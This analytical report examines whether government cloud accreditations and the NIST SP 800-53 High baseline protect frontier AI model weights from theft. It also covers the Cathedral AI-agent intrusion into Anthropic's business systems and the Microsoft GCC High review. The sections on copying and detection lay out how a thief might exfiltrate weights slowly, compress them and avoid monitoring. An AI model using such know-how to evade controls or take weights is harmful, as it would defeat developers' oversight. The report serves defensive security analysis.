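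Some rows of the AC-7 table matter much more than others for protecting the weights. Someone who guessed an agency employee's password could send prompts to Claude but could not download the model. An administrator's account would be far more dangerous in an attacker's hands, so the login limits at Google, Palantir and Anthropic help protect the copy that serves agencies. Anthropic also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on its side of the service, which helps defend against a malicious employee. But the table has no row for the researchers who work with Claude's weights on Anthropic's internal systems. Every organization in the table would still meet its part of AC-7 even if Anthropic had no login limit on those systems.

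A host's accreditation makes it easier for a product to qualify, but the product itself must still be included in the assessment. The 2025 press release promised Claude for Government at FedRAMP High and IL5, and described both Palantir's environment and Google's infrastructure as accredited to IL5. Anthropic's current table, however, lists IL5 as "Not included". Claude on Vertex AI also lacks IL5, although Google Cloud is committed to certifying its entire US infrastructure at that level.

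### What IL4, IL5 and IL6 add

The Defense Department's impact levels use the same NIST controls as FedRAMP and add requirements for military data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) lists the added requirements in a guide. Databricks marks these requirements with asterisks in its list of customer duties, and they apply only to customers that have to follow the DISA guide.

| Level | Data it permits | Main addition to FedRAMP |
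|---|---|---|
| IL4 | CUI | Extra defense controls |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified national security systems | Stricter separation from customers outside the government |
| IL6 | Classified data up to secret | Staff with security clearances, and networks for secret data |

Civilian agencies can put CUI into Claude for Government without any of these levels. The levels matter in narrower cases, such as export-controlled weapons data, for which Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock in GovCloud because neither Claude for Government nor Vertex AI is an IL5 environment. The levels also don't guarantee that the military will use Claude. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026.

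The department chose these additions to protect its data, but several of them would also hinder someone trying to steal model weights. With fewer outside customers on the same machines, an attacker has fewer ways in. Security clearances reduce the chance that an administrator is working for a foreign government, and a remote attacker would have trouble reaching a network for secret data. The IL6 copy is probably among the best protected copies of any Claude model.

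That protection may not matter much to a thief who just wants a model with Claude's general abilities, since they could target similar weights on a commercial network instead of a secret one. But the Gov models are separate versions, so a spy interested in how the government uses AI might want them specifically.

### Anthropic's view that models are components

Agencies sometimes ask whether Claude's models are themselves FedRAMP authorized. Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* says that FedRAMP and the impact levels certify cloud services, and that "AI models are software components, not cloud services". Customers stay compliant through the platform that hosts the model.

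This describes the rules accurately, and in effect Anthropic is acknowledging that no certification covers Claude's weights themselves. A host's assessment can cover the copy that serves agencies, but not an identical copy on another machine.

Anthropic's marketing has been less precise. Its 2025 announcement about Vertex AI stated that "Claude models are now authorized for FedRAMP High", which a reader could easily take to mean that someone had approved the model itself. Amazon adds to the confusion by clearing models for GovCloud individually. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced approval for four named models "within Amazon Bedrock".

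Two of those four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The other two were versions of Llama 3, whose weights Meta publishes for download. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* reported the approvals for both developers' models together. Amazon obtained the same FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval for Llama as for Claude, whose weights Anthropic guards closely, so the approval cannot depend on whether a model's weights are secret. Amazon may well guard Claude's weights more carefully than Llama's, since it has commercial reasons to, but the accreditation is not evidence that it does.

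The accredited copies also did not include the models a thief would have wanted most. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models only as possible later additions. The delay has since shortened for Claude for Government, which typically receives new models soon after their commercial release.

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure

OpenAI has its own certification but also uses hosts. Agencies can run ChatGPT Gov themselves using Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft hosts the model and the agency runs the application, so the agency takes on duties that Anthropic and Palantir perform in Claude for Government. OpenAI's table of accreditations by product has no row for ChatGPT Gov, presumably because its status depends on Microsoft's accreditation and on how each agency sets it up.

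The same table shows OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex at FedRAMP High and IL5 on AWS GovCloud, while the products OpenAI certified itself are at Moderate. As with Claude, an agency gets the higher level from the host. OpenAI's models now run for government customers in at least three places: OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's.

### Why one well-guarded copy changes little

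A developer loses control of its model if someone steals any copy of the weights, so the total risk depends on every copy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the accredited copy has a 0.5% chance of theft each year and the developer's other copies together have a 5% chance.

The chance that no copy is stolen during the year is 0.995 × 0.95, or about 94.5%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5.5%. The other rows below change one assumption at a time.

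| Situation (all numbers invented) | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Accredited copy 0.5%, other copies 5% | 5.5% |
| Accredited copy made perfectly secure | 5.0% |
| Risk to the other copies halved | 3.0% |
| Two more accredited copies added, at 0.5% each | 6.4% |

Making the accredited copy perfectly secure lowers the risk of losing the weights by only about half a percentage point, while halving the risk elsewhere lowers it by about five times as much. In the last row, offering the model on two more accredited platforms gives the developer more accreditations to advertise but raises the risk, because each platform needs a copy.

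The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which is doubtful because an attacker with the right stolen login might reach several copies at once. But the assumption barely affects the result. The total would be 5% if every theft of the accredited copy came with a theft of another copy, and 5.5% if the two never happened in the same year. As long as the risk to the other copies stays at 5%, securing the accredited copy perfectly cannot lower the total by more than half a percentage point.

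Securing the accredited copy might change that risk, though. If the developer fixes a login system that its researchers also use, the other copies become safer too. But a determined thief could respond by attacking the other copies harder, which would push their risk above 5%.

The example also assumes that the developer's own copies are the less secure ones. If the hosted copy had the 5% risk and the developer's copies the 0.5%, eliminating the hosted copy's risk would cut the total from 5.5% to 0.5%. A host protects the copy it holds with guards who keep strangers out of the building, staff checks that make a dishonest administrator less likely, and barriers that keep customers out of each other's files. Giving weights to a host with none of these controls would be much riskier, and accreditation is reasonable evidence that Amazon and Google are not such hosts.

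The physical security of Amazon's and Google's data centers may also help protect some of the other copies, including research weights, since Anthropic rents much of its computing power for research from the two companies. However, Anthropic is the customer in that arrangement, so it has the duties that an agency has in the AC-7 example. It decides which researchers have accounts and which files they can copy, and the host's assessor does not check those decisions.

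### The Cathedral intrusion

On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has identified the vendors or the flaws.

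Cathedral wrote in a draft report that the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. It ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which allows outsiders to look for and report flaws.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but says Cathedral never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. It also accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing.

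The companies also disagree about how hard the target was to breach. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells security services and has raised $160 million from investors, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

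None of this contradicts the accreditations in the first table. Sales and personnel software doesn't process agency prompts, and breaking into it would not normally let an intruder read or alter them, so it is probably outside the scope of every product that agencies use. Some of the IT software could fall within the scope of Claude for Government if Anthropic's staff also used it to manage the computers or accounts with which they run that product.

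The intrusion is mildly encouraging about the weights, because the systems Cathedral entered did not give it direct access to them. But it was a weak test, because if Cathedral limited its access as it claims, it may have stopped well before trying to reach the weights, and a foreign intelligence service would not stop there. An unnamed Trump administration official was more worried, telling the *Washington Post* that Chinese hackers might not be far behind a group of novices. That concern is reasonable for business software, but it does not show that the same hackers could take the weights.

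Business systems can still help someone planning to steal model weights. Internal messages can show who works on which model, salary records might suggest who would be open to a bribe, and meeting transcripts could help an attacker impersonate a colleague convincingly. Even if Anthropic had already held the FedRAMP certification it is seeking for Claude Enterprise, it probably would not have covered most of these systems.

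## The NIST SP 800-53 High baseline tested against theft of a weight file

The accreditations of ChatGPT and Claude probably don't cover the machines that hold their developers' most valuable weights. Suppose a developer applied the full High baseline, the strictest of NIST's three lists of controls, to the cluster that stores its best model. How well this would protect the weights depends on which controls the baseline includes, how the developer fills in their details, and who the thief is.

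NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53B, lists the High baseline's 370 entries, which NIST selected from a much longer catalog of security controls. A developer that implemented all 370 would stop many thieves and slow others down. But NIST omitted several of the most relevant catalog entries from every baseline, including the one on preventing exfiltration, which is the unauthorized copying of data out of a system.

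### How a control is built

NIST's catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, sorts controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and SC for system and communications protection. Each control has a base text that states the main requirement. Most also have numbered enhancements that add to it, and many have blanks that the organization fills in.

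The base text of SC-7, boundary protection, requires an organization to monitor and control communications at the edges of its system. The High baseline includes seven of SC-7's 26 current enhancements. One of them, SC-7(5), requires the organization to block all network traffic it has not specifically allowed.

The enhancement on exfiltration, SC-7(10), is not among the seven. According to myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, it requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at a frequency the organization chooses, which could be weekly or every three years. NIST treats the chosen value as a permanent part of the control, so an assessor will hold the company to it.

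FedRAMP requires providers to fill in every blank in the controls and document the result, and it sets some of the values itself. According to Google Cloud, FedRAMP has required under SA-9(5) since 2020 that high-impact data services be located in the United States or territories under its jurisdiction. But Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*, a copy of the FedRAMP High version, leaves the frequency of exfiltration tests to the organization.

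Some blanks determine what a control protects. SC-28(1) requires encryption of stored information, but the organization specifies which information and on which machines. A developer that wrote only "customer records" could leave its weights unencrypted and still meet the control. The rest of this test assumes that the developer names the weights wherever it can.

### How an assessor checks a control

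A companion guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors a procedure for each control. NIST describes these procedures as a starting point that assessors can tailor. They use three methods, which *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide, defines as follows:

- To examine is to review or observe things such as policies, settings and records.
- To interview is to discuss the control with the people involved.
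- To test is to operate a mechanism or activity under set conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

AC-6 (least privilege), for example, requires that people and programs have only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An assessor might examine the list of accounts that can read the weight file, interview the manager who approves additions to it, and sign in as an ordinary researcher to try to open the file. If the system blocks the attempt, that part of the control works.

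The value of an assessment depends on the effort put into it. The guide describes that effort by depth, which is how rigorous the work is, and coverage, which is how much of the system it includes. Depth can be basic, focused or comprehensive, according to The Art of Service's *Assessment Attribute*. An assessor who reads the access policy and samples five accounts has done much less than one who tries every route to the file, but both could report that AC-6 is satisfied.

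Assessors also have limited power to question the developer's judgment about what access its staff need. If managers decide that all 600 researchers need to download the weights, the assessor can ask for the reasoning, but AC-6 doesn't limit how many people can have access.

When NIST announced a draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it said that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results". But NIST acknowledges in SP 800-53B that assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one at a time. It suggests grouping controls by the capability they provide together, because a system can fail one control and still have the capability it needs.

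Controls might also each pass when assessed separately while their combination leaves an easy way to reach the weights. Suppose the access list is short, the network blocks traffic by default, and monitoring works, but one documented exception lets the cluster send backups to a storage service that hundreds of employees can read. An assessor would be more likely to notice this if the developer had defined "keeping the weights inside the cluster" as a capability and asked for an assessment of it.

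### The relevant controls at each stage of a theft

A thief has to get into the developer's systems, reach the file and copy it out, preferably undetected. The table lists some of the controls that matter at each stage. The middle columns separate NIST's High baseline from the additions in FedRAMP's Class D list for the older Rev5 route, which applies to the platform that Claude for Government runs on.

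| Stage | In NIST's High baseline | Added by FedRAMP's Class D | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining a foothold | Multi-factor login, IA-2(1) and (2); approved software only, CM-7(5); supplier reviews, SR-6 | Benchmarks for fixing flaws, SI-2(3); signed software, CM-14 | Records of components' origins, SR-4; threat hunting, RA-10 |
| Reaching the file | Least privilege, AC-6; isolation of components, SC-7(21); encryption of stored data, SC-28(1) | Limits on programs' privileges, AC-6(8) | Dual authorization, AC-3(2); protected storage of keys, SC-28(3) |
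| Copying it out | Traffic blocked by default, SC-7(5); control of encrypted traffic, AC-4(4) | Exfiltration prevention, SC-7(10) | Limits on the capacity of hidden channels, SC-31(2) |
| Avoiding detection | Monitoring of traffic in and out, SI-4(4); monitoring of privileged users, SI-4(20); separate storage of logs, AU-9(2) | Analysis of traffic for covert exfiltration, SI-4(18); handling of insider incidents, IR-4(6) | Decoys, SC-26; monitoring for leaked information, AU-13 |

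A developer can adopt anything in the last two columns, and NIST encourages organizations to add controls from the catalog when the baseline isn't enough. But someone who knows only that a cluster meets the High baseline can't assume the developer has added them.

### Gaining a foothold

The baseline is strong against the ordinary ways an outsider might get in, which are through a stolen password, an unpatched flaw, or a supplier. It requires a second proof of identity for every staff account, as even the Low baseline does, so a stolen password is not enough on its own. Machines may run only approved software, and the developer must scan for vulnerabilities, fix them, and have an independent team try to break in.

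The High baseline is weaker on how quickly flaws must be fixed, because SI-2 requires organizations to install security updates but lets them set their own deadline. FedRAMP adds SI-2(3), which makes providers measure how long fixes take and set benchmarks. This is more useful against attackers who exploit new flaws within days.

The supply-chain family, SR, covers the equipment and software that the developer buys. At High, the developer must review suppliers, take steps against counterfeit parts, and protect components from tampering throughout development. These measures help against someone who plants a weakness in a server before delivery. No baseline includes the catalog's fuller control on provenance, which would require the developer to document where components came from and who has handled them.

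An employee already has some access to the developer's systems. PS-3 requires the developer to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them under conditions the developer chooses. Its four enhancements cover clearances and formal briefings for classified work, extra criteria for information that needs special protection, and citizenship. No NIST baseline includes any of them, although FedRAMP adds the one on special protection at Classes C and D. Screening would probably catch an applicant with a relevant criminal record, but it is much less likely to catch a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service recruits two years after they are hired.

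### Reaching the file

Most intruders start somewhere other than the weight store. The High baseline puts several barriers in between:

- AC-6 and its enhancements limit who has administrator powers and require the developer to review and log their use.
- AC-5, separation of duties, divides sensitive jobs among several people, so that the person who grants access isn't also the one who checks the logs.
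- SC-7(21) isolates chosen parts of the system from each other, which could put the weight store behind its own boundary.
- AC-2(12) requires the developer to watch accounts for unusual use.

The encryption required by SC-28(1) protects weights from someone who steals a disk or copies the stored file without the key. But the machines that run a model have to decrypt its weights first, and any account with enough control over those machines may be able to read them. A thief may therefore target an administrator's account instead of trying to break the encryption.

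Dual authorization addresses this directly by requiring two people to approve an action. The catalog has five dual-authorization enhancements, covering privileged commands and other chosen actions, audit records, system changes, deletion of backups, and wiping of storage media. No NIST baseline includes any of them, and FedRAMP adds none at Class D.

The High baseline's omission of dual authorization is serious for weights, since one dishonest administrator, or someone impersonating one, may be enough to steal them. Researchers load and move weights constantly, so requiring a second approval each time would slow them down. A developer could require it only for exporting weights from the cluster, which should be rare. Anthropic already requires two people to approve sensitive operations on its side of Claude for Government, so it has gone beyond the High baseline in this respect.

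### Copying the file out

The size of the file makes it harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the minimum transfer time in seconds is 8 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

| Outbound capacity | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
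| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

These times assume that the thief gets the entire connection and needs every byte. With only a tenth of the connection, the theft would take ten times as long. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model might reduce each parameter to half a byte before sending it, which would halve the time.

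The High baseline sets no limit on outbound capacity. It controls where traffic may go, through SC-7(5) and SC-7(8), the second of which routes chosen traffic through authenticated intermediary servers. It also includes AC-4(4), which prevents encrypted traffic from bypassing the checks on information flows. These are good defenses if the developer keeps the list of permitted destinations short. But if the developer permits a connection of 1 gigabit per second to a commercial storage service, a thief who can use that connection could take the file in an afternoon.

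The catalog's "maximum bandwidth" enhancement, SC-31(2), concerns covert channels, which are ways of leaking information through features not designed for communication. The organization chooses the limit, and no baseline includes the enhancement. SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration, doesn't specify a rate either. Its guidance, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, suggests looking for departures from the expected volume and type of traffic and disconnecting external connections except when they are needed.

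How low a developer could set a limit depends on what the cluster does. A cluster whose model produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about four bytes each, needs only 32 megabits per second to send its answers. A thief who used all of that capacity would need almost three days to copy a terabyte. A storage cluster that serves no customers could have a much lower limit. At about 250 kilobits per second, copying a terabyte would take a year.

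Research is harder to accommodate because developers have legitimate reasons to move large checkpoints between data centers. They would need a fast route for those transfers and strict control over its use, which dual authorization would also help provide.

A network limit doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte. The baseline also has controls for this. MP-7 restricts or prohibits types of storage media, PE-3 controls who enters the building, and PE-16 covers equipment that people bring in or take out. But the developer decides which media to restrict on which systems, so it could comply with MP-7 without banning portable drives from the machines with the most direct access to the weights.

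### Avoiding detection

Monitoring can't recover weights after the theft, so an alert has to come early enough for someone to interrupt the transfer. Staff would have about two hours to notice the alert, decide it was real and cut the connection if the weights were leaving at 1 gigabit per second, and nine days at 10 megabits per second. Limiting the connection's capacity would therefore make the monitoring controls useful for prevention as well as investigation.

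The High baseline requires extensive monitoring. SI-4 and its enhancements require automated analysis in near real time, monitoring of inbound and outbound traffic, alerts, and additional monitoring of privileged users. The audit controls require the developer to store logs on a separate system and protect them cryptographically, so an intruder who took over the weight store would have trouble erasing the evidence. The baseline also requires an incident response team.

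But the baseline omits SI-4(18), which requires an organization to analyze outbound traffic for covert exfiltration. This matters because a careful thief would avoid a sudden large transfer and send the weights slowly, at times and to destinations that looked routine. The baseline also omits SI-4(11), which covers anomalies in communications traffic. FedRAMP adds SI-4(18) at both Class C and Class D of the Rev5 route, and SI-4(11) at Class D. For this stage of a theft, FedRAMP's version is clearly better suited to weights than NIST's original.

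Decoys would be especially easy for an AI developer to set up. It could place a worthless file with a convincing name next to the real weights and raise an alarm if anyone opened it. The catalog includes SC-26, a control for decoys, and SI-20, a control for marking data so that its owner can tell if it has left the organization. Neither control is in the High baseline or on FedRAMP's Class D list.

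### High harm and strong attackers

Severe harm is a reason to expect capable attackers, but a High rating does not specify an attacker that the controls must withstand. The baseline therefore does not automatically correspond to a level on RAND's scale.

NIST lists several conditions that the baselines do not address, including that "insider threats exist within organizations" and that advanced persistent threats do too. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-resourced attacker, often a state, that pursues its target over a long period. NIST advises that an organization facing either condition will likely need additional controls.

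Both conditions apply to a leading AI developer. NIST's guidance therefore implies that the High baseline alone is probably inadequate for frontier weights. A developer that followed the guidance would start with High and add controls such as dual authorization and exfiltration prevention.

The High baseline makes theft by an employee harder by requiring training on insider threats, separation of duties and monitoring of privileged users, but the more specialized insider controls are outside it. PM-12, which requires an insider threat program, belongs to a family of controls that organizations apply company-wide, separately from the security baselines. FedRAMP's Class D list omits that whole family, though it includes IR-4(6), on handling incidents that involve insiders.

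Another problem is that a system can be rated High overall but lower for confidentiality. NIST then lets organizations drop or weaken some controls that support only confidentiality. The ten controls eligible for this include those on storing and transporting media, information left behind in shared computing resources, and removing maintenance equipment.

A cluster rated High for availability and Low for confidentiality could therefore lose several controls that would hinder a thief, if a risk assessment supported it. The damage would be limited, because the main controls against theft (AC-6, SC-7 and SC-28) aren't on that list. A developer that rated its weights High for confidentiality could not remove controls this way.

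### Two developers that both comply

Tailoring is NIST's term for adjusting a baseline to a particular system. It includes filling in values that controls leave blank, adding controls, deciding where each control applies, and replacing impractical controls with other measures. Organizations may weigh cost, schedule and performance when tailoring.

The two developers in the next table are hypothetical. Both have applied the High baseline to the cluster that holds their weights, but this time the second has not named the weights everywhere it could.

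| Decision | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights (AC-6) | 15 engineers | 600 researchers |
| Where the cluster can send data (SC-7(5)) | Two internal addresses | Any account at three cloud services |
| What to encrypt in storage (SC-28(1)) | Weights and customer data | Customer data |
| Time allowed to install urgent fixes (SI-2) | 3 days | 60 days |
| Two-person approval for exports (AC-3(2)) | Added | Not added |

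A good assessor would challenge the second developer, particularly on access. But the baseline doesn't specify a number of people, a list of destinations or a deadline that the assessor could cite. If the company could justify its choices and had followed them, it could receive the same result as the first developer, even though its weights would be far easier to steal.

NIST requires organizations that tailor the baseline to account for every control, record their reasons for leaving any out, and have a responsible official approve the plan. A substitute control should give comparable protection, but judgments about what is comparable can vary a lot. For example, NIST suggests that a small organization might replace separation of duties with more frequent audits, targeted training or stronger screening. One trusted person could then hold powers over the weights that the baseline would normally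 divide.

FedRAMP reduces these differences, but doesn't eliminate them, by setting some of the values itself and having its own staff review the package. When it tightened the location rule for High data in 2020, it put an asterisk in its marketplace next to some of Google's certified services because they did not meet the new rule. Google Cloud says some of those services still await review of updated evidence, and it recommends that customers use encryption to reduce the risk in the meantime. The services kept their FedRAMP High status, so a customer who checked only that status would not have known they didn't meet the location rule.

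### What the baseline does well

A developer that applied the whole baseline competently would be a much harder target than one with an ordinary corporate network. Most thieves would have to get past multi-factor logins, approved software lists, internal boundaries and monitoring, any of which could stop or reveal them. The baseline also covers things a company focused on software might neglect, such as visitor records, disposal of old disks, and the accounts of people who have just left.

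The baseline also makes the developer keep track of its own systems. CM-8 requires an inventory of components, and CM-12 requires the organization to identify where specified information is located and who has access to it. If the developer specified its weights under CM-12, it would need an up-to-date record of the machines that process and store them. For a company whose researchers copy checkpoints freely, producing that record could be one of the most useful parts of meeting the baseline.

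The paperwork also has some value. Having to write down each exception and get it approved gives a developer a chance to reconsider and leaves a record for a later investigator. An outsider who could read the completed plan would learn far more from it than from the word "High", because the plan shows how the developer filled in every blank.

### Why the number of controls varies

Sources give different totals for the controls in FedRAMP's High and Moderate baselines. Google Cloud gives 421 for High and 325 for Moderate, while Elevate Consult counted 410 and 323. The larger numbers match the older baselines, which FedRAMP built from Revision 4 of NIST's catalog. The smaller numbers are for the baselines it adopted in 2023, based on Revision 5.

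| List | Entries at High |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP, from Revision 4 | 421 |
| FedRAMP, from Revision 5 (2023) | 410 |
| FedRAMP Class D on the Rev5 route (2026) | 409 |
| NIST's own baseline, Revision 5 | 370 |

The 2026 list is one entry shorter because it omits CA-5, which requires a plan for correcting known weaknesses. It includes the other 369 entries in NIST's baseline, and FedRAMP adds 40 of its own.

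The drop from 421 to 410 does not mean that FedRAMP High became weaker. NIST merged many entries when it revised the catalog. For example, it folded two enhancements on multi-factor login for people working directly at a machine into IA-2(1) and IA-2(2). The total is also a poor measure of protection because it counts every base control and enhancement equally, so emergency lighting counts as much as least privilege.

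### SP 800-53 in developers' safety frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will protect their weights as their models become more capable. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed SP 800-53, along with RAND's study and the commercial audit scheme SOC 2, among the guidance and standards with which the company's weight security should align where appropriate. The policy did not commit Anthropic to the High baseline or any other, so the citation shows only that the company consulted the catalog.

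Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale instead, recommending protection between SL2 and SL4 depending on what a model could do. Neither of these versions of the two companies' frameworks ranked the High baseline on RAND's scale. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

Under NIST's stated assumptions, the baselines do not address malicious insiders, who are among the attackers considered at SL3, or the state intelligence services considered at SL4 and SL5. The High baseline was therefore not designed for SL3 or above, and on its own it probably provides roughly SL2 security. A developer might reach SL3 or above by setting strict values for the parameters the controls leave open and adding the missing controls.

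## Microsoft GCC High: how independent and how thorough the assessors are

The High baseline leaves many decisions to the company that applies it, so its value depends on how thoroughly the assessor checks and whether anyone acts on the findings. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is an unusually well-documented test of both. It is a version of Office 365 services, such as email and Teams, for sensitive government data. FedRAMP approved it in December 2024, although FedRAMP's own reviewers had recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

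ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, revealed this in March 2026. Its reporters drew on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors, some anonymously. Microsoft acknowledges the dispute lasted years, but says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and that its products meet FedRAMP's requirements. GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, did not answer written questions about GCC High.

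### A review that lasted almost five years

GCC High took the agency path, in which an agency authorizes a product first and FedRAMP reviews the package afterward. Microsoft hired an assessor, and the Justice Department then evaluated the product itself. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April.

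FedRAMP's reviewers quickly noticed that GCC High lacked data flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where it is encrypted. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. After some months, according to ProPublica, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where data is encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers supplied a template, but they never got the detail they wanted, even for email. Former members of the team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams.

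John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the lack of a drawing standard and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". That may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Two people who had helped build Microsoft's cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which contain decades-old code, and a clearer standard would not have solved that problem.

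In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had spent 480 hours on the package and held 18 technical sessions with the company. A few months earlier, Chinese state hackers had broken into GCC, the cheaper version of the product. Conrad understood from a call with a White House official that he had support for standing firm.

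By then, however, other agencies and many defense contractors were using GCC High. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Rogers sided with him. She had signed the authorization, so without FedRAMP's approval she would have borne much of the blame for a serious breach. Pentagon officials also called to ask about the delay, because contractors that used GCC High had begun to worry that they were breaking defense rules.

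Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. The team worked through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with vulnerability scanning and with how promptly Microsoft fixed flaws. But in its summary, the team warned that refusing authorization "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", and it judged approval with conditions to be a "better value". FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024.

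The conditions provided for continued government oversight. FedRAMP also attached a cover report. According to people familiar with the report, FedRAMP used it to list the deficiencies, note unknown risks, and urge agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. Microsoft says it has met the conditions and that FedRAMP never passed on the reviewers' criticisms.

There was a reasonable argument for approving GCC High, but it concerned the consequences of refusing and gives an outsider no reason to believe that the product was secure. Each agency authorizes its own use, so a refusal would not have immediately removed the product from the Justice Department. The conditions attached to the approval also gave FedRAMP some influence over a service that agencies were going to keep using anyway.

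The security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department also did not mention that engineers in China helped maintain the system, although the department barred foreigners from such work without a waiver. A Justice employee told ProPublica that department officials learned of the practice from the newsroom's 2025 reporting. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020, and it has since ended the practice in government systems.

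### How FedRAMP recognizes, supervises and removes assessors

A firm that wants to assess cloud services for FedRAMP first needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body. The firm must spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity inspection program before it can be considered. A2LA checks the staff's technical competence and the firm's compliance with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection organizations. FedRAMP then reviews A2LA's recommendation and makes the final decision.

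FedRAMP (2026) also sets the rules for keeping recognition. The main ones are:

| Rule for assessors | What can happen if a firm breaks it |
|---|---|
| Pass an A2LA review every year and a full reassessment every two years | It has 75 days to correct problems; after that, FedRAMP's marketplace lists it as "in remediation" and it owes FedRAMP a corrective action plan |
| Complete at least two assessments for Class B, C or D every two years | It loses recognition unless FedRAMP accepts its plan |
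| Do not assess a service within two years of giving advice on it | FedRAMP can require a meeting or a corrective action plan, or revoke recognition |
| Do not let the provider's demands influence an assessment | FedRAMP can require a corrective action plan |

An assessment firm can regain recognition after one revocation but not after two. Assessors must report any foreign ownership or influence each year, and any change in foreign control within 48 hours.

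The staffing requirements are modest for a product as large as GCC High. In an earlier update to its rules, A2LA described a standard team of three people, or two for some lighter assessments. A FedRAMP notice on assessor qualifications called for a senior assessor with at least five years' experience to sign off on the team's work.

The ban on consulting applies to one service at a time. A firm could therefore help a company prepare one product for FedRAMP while assessing another, which would give it two reasons to keep the client happy. The provider still chooses and pays the firm, and FedRAMP's recognition rules don't limit how many years in a row a firm may assess the same service.

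FedRAMP disciplined an assessor, Kratos, over GCC High. Kratos had replaced Microsoft's first assessor, Coalfire. FedRAMP's staff thought Kratos "should be pushing back" on Microsoft more and placed it on a corrective action plan, which can eventually lead to loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors additional training.

### What changed in 2026

FedRAMP's first policy, from 2011, relied on outside firms for assessments. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that the later FedRAMP statute made FedRAMP responsible for assessments but let it use independent assessors to check and vouch for providers' materials. Private firms still do nearly all of the testing. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) describes direct government assessment as "extremely rare" and limits it to services that FedRAMP has chosen to prioritize.

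The new rules give assessors less influence over the outcome on the program path, which OpenAI took for ChatGPT. According to FedRAMP, assessors on this path no longer recommend for or against certification or write a separate report. They give their findings to the provider, which includes them in its own package. The findings must include any failures and areas of dispute, and the assessor must check that the provider has not improperly altered them. On the agency path, officials still rely on assessors for a complete recommendation in most cases.

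Providers must now submit their own applications. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply for them, but found that this caused confusion about who was responsible. Providers are also accountable for the accuracy and completeness of the entire package, including anything an assessor or consultant wrote. Bergin had told ProPublica that if FedRAMP didn't accept its own approved auditors' answers, "that's not a 'me' problem", but the 2026 rules would make the provider responsible for those answers.

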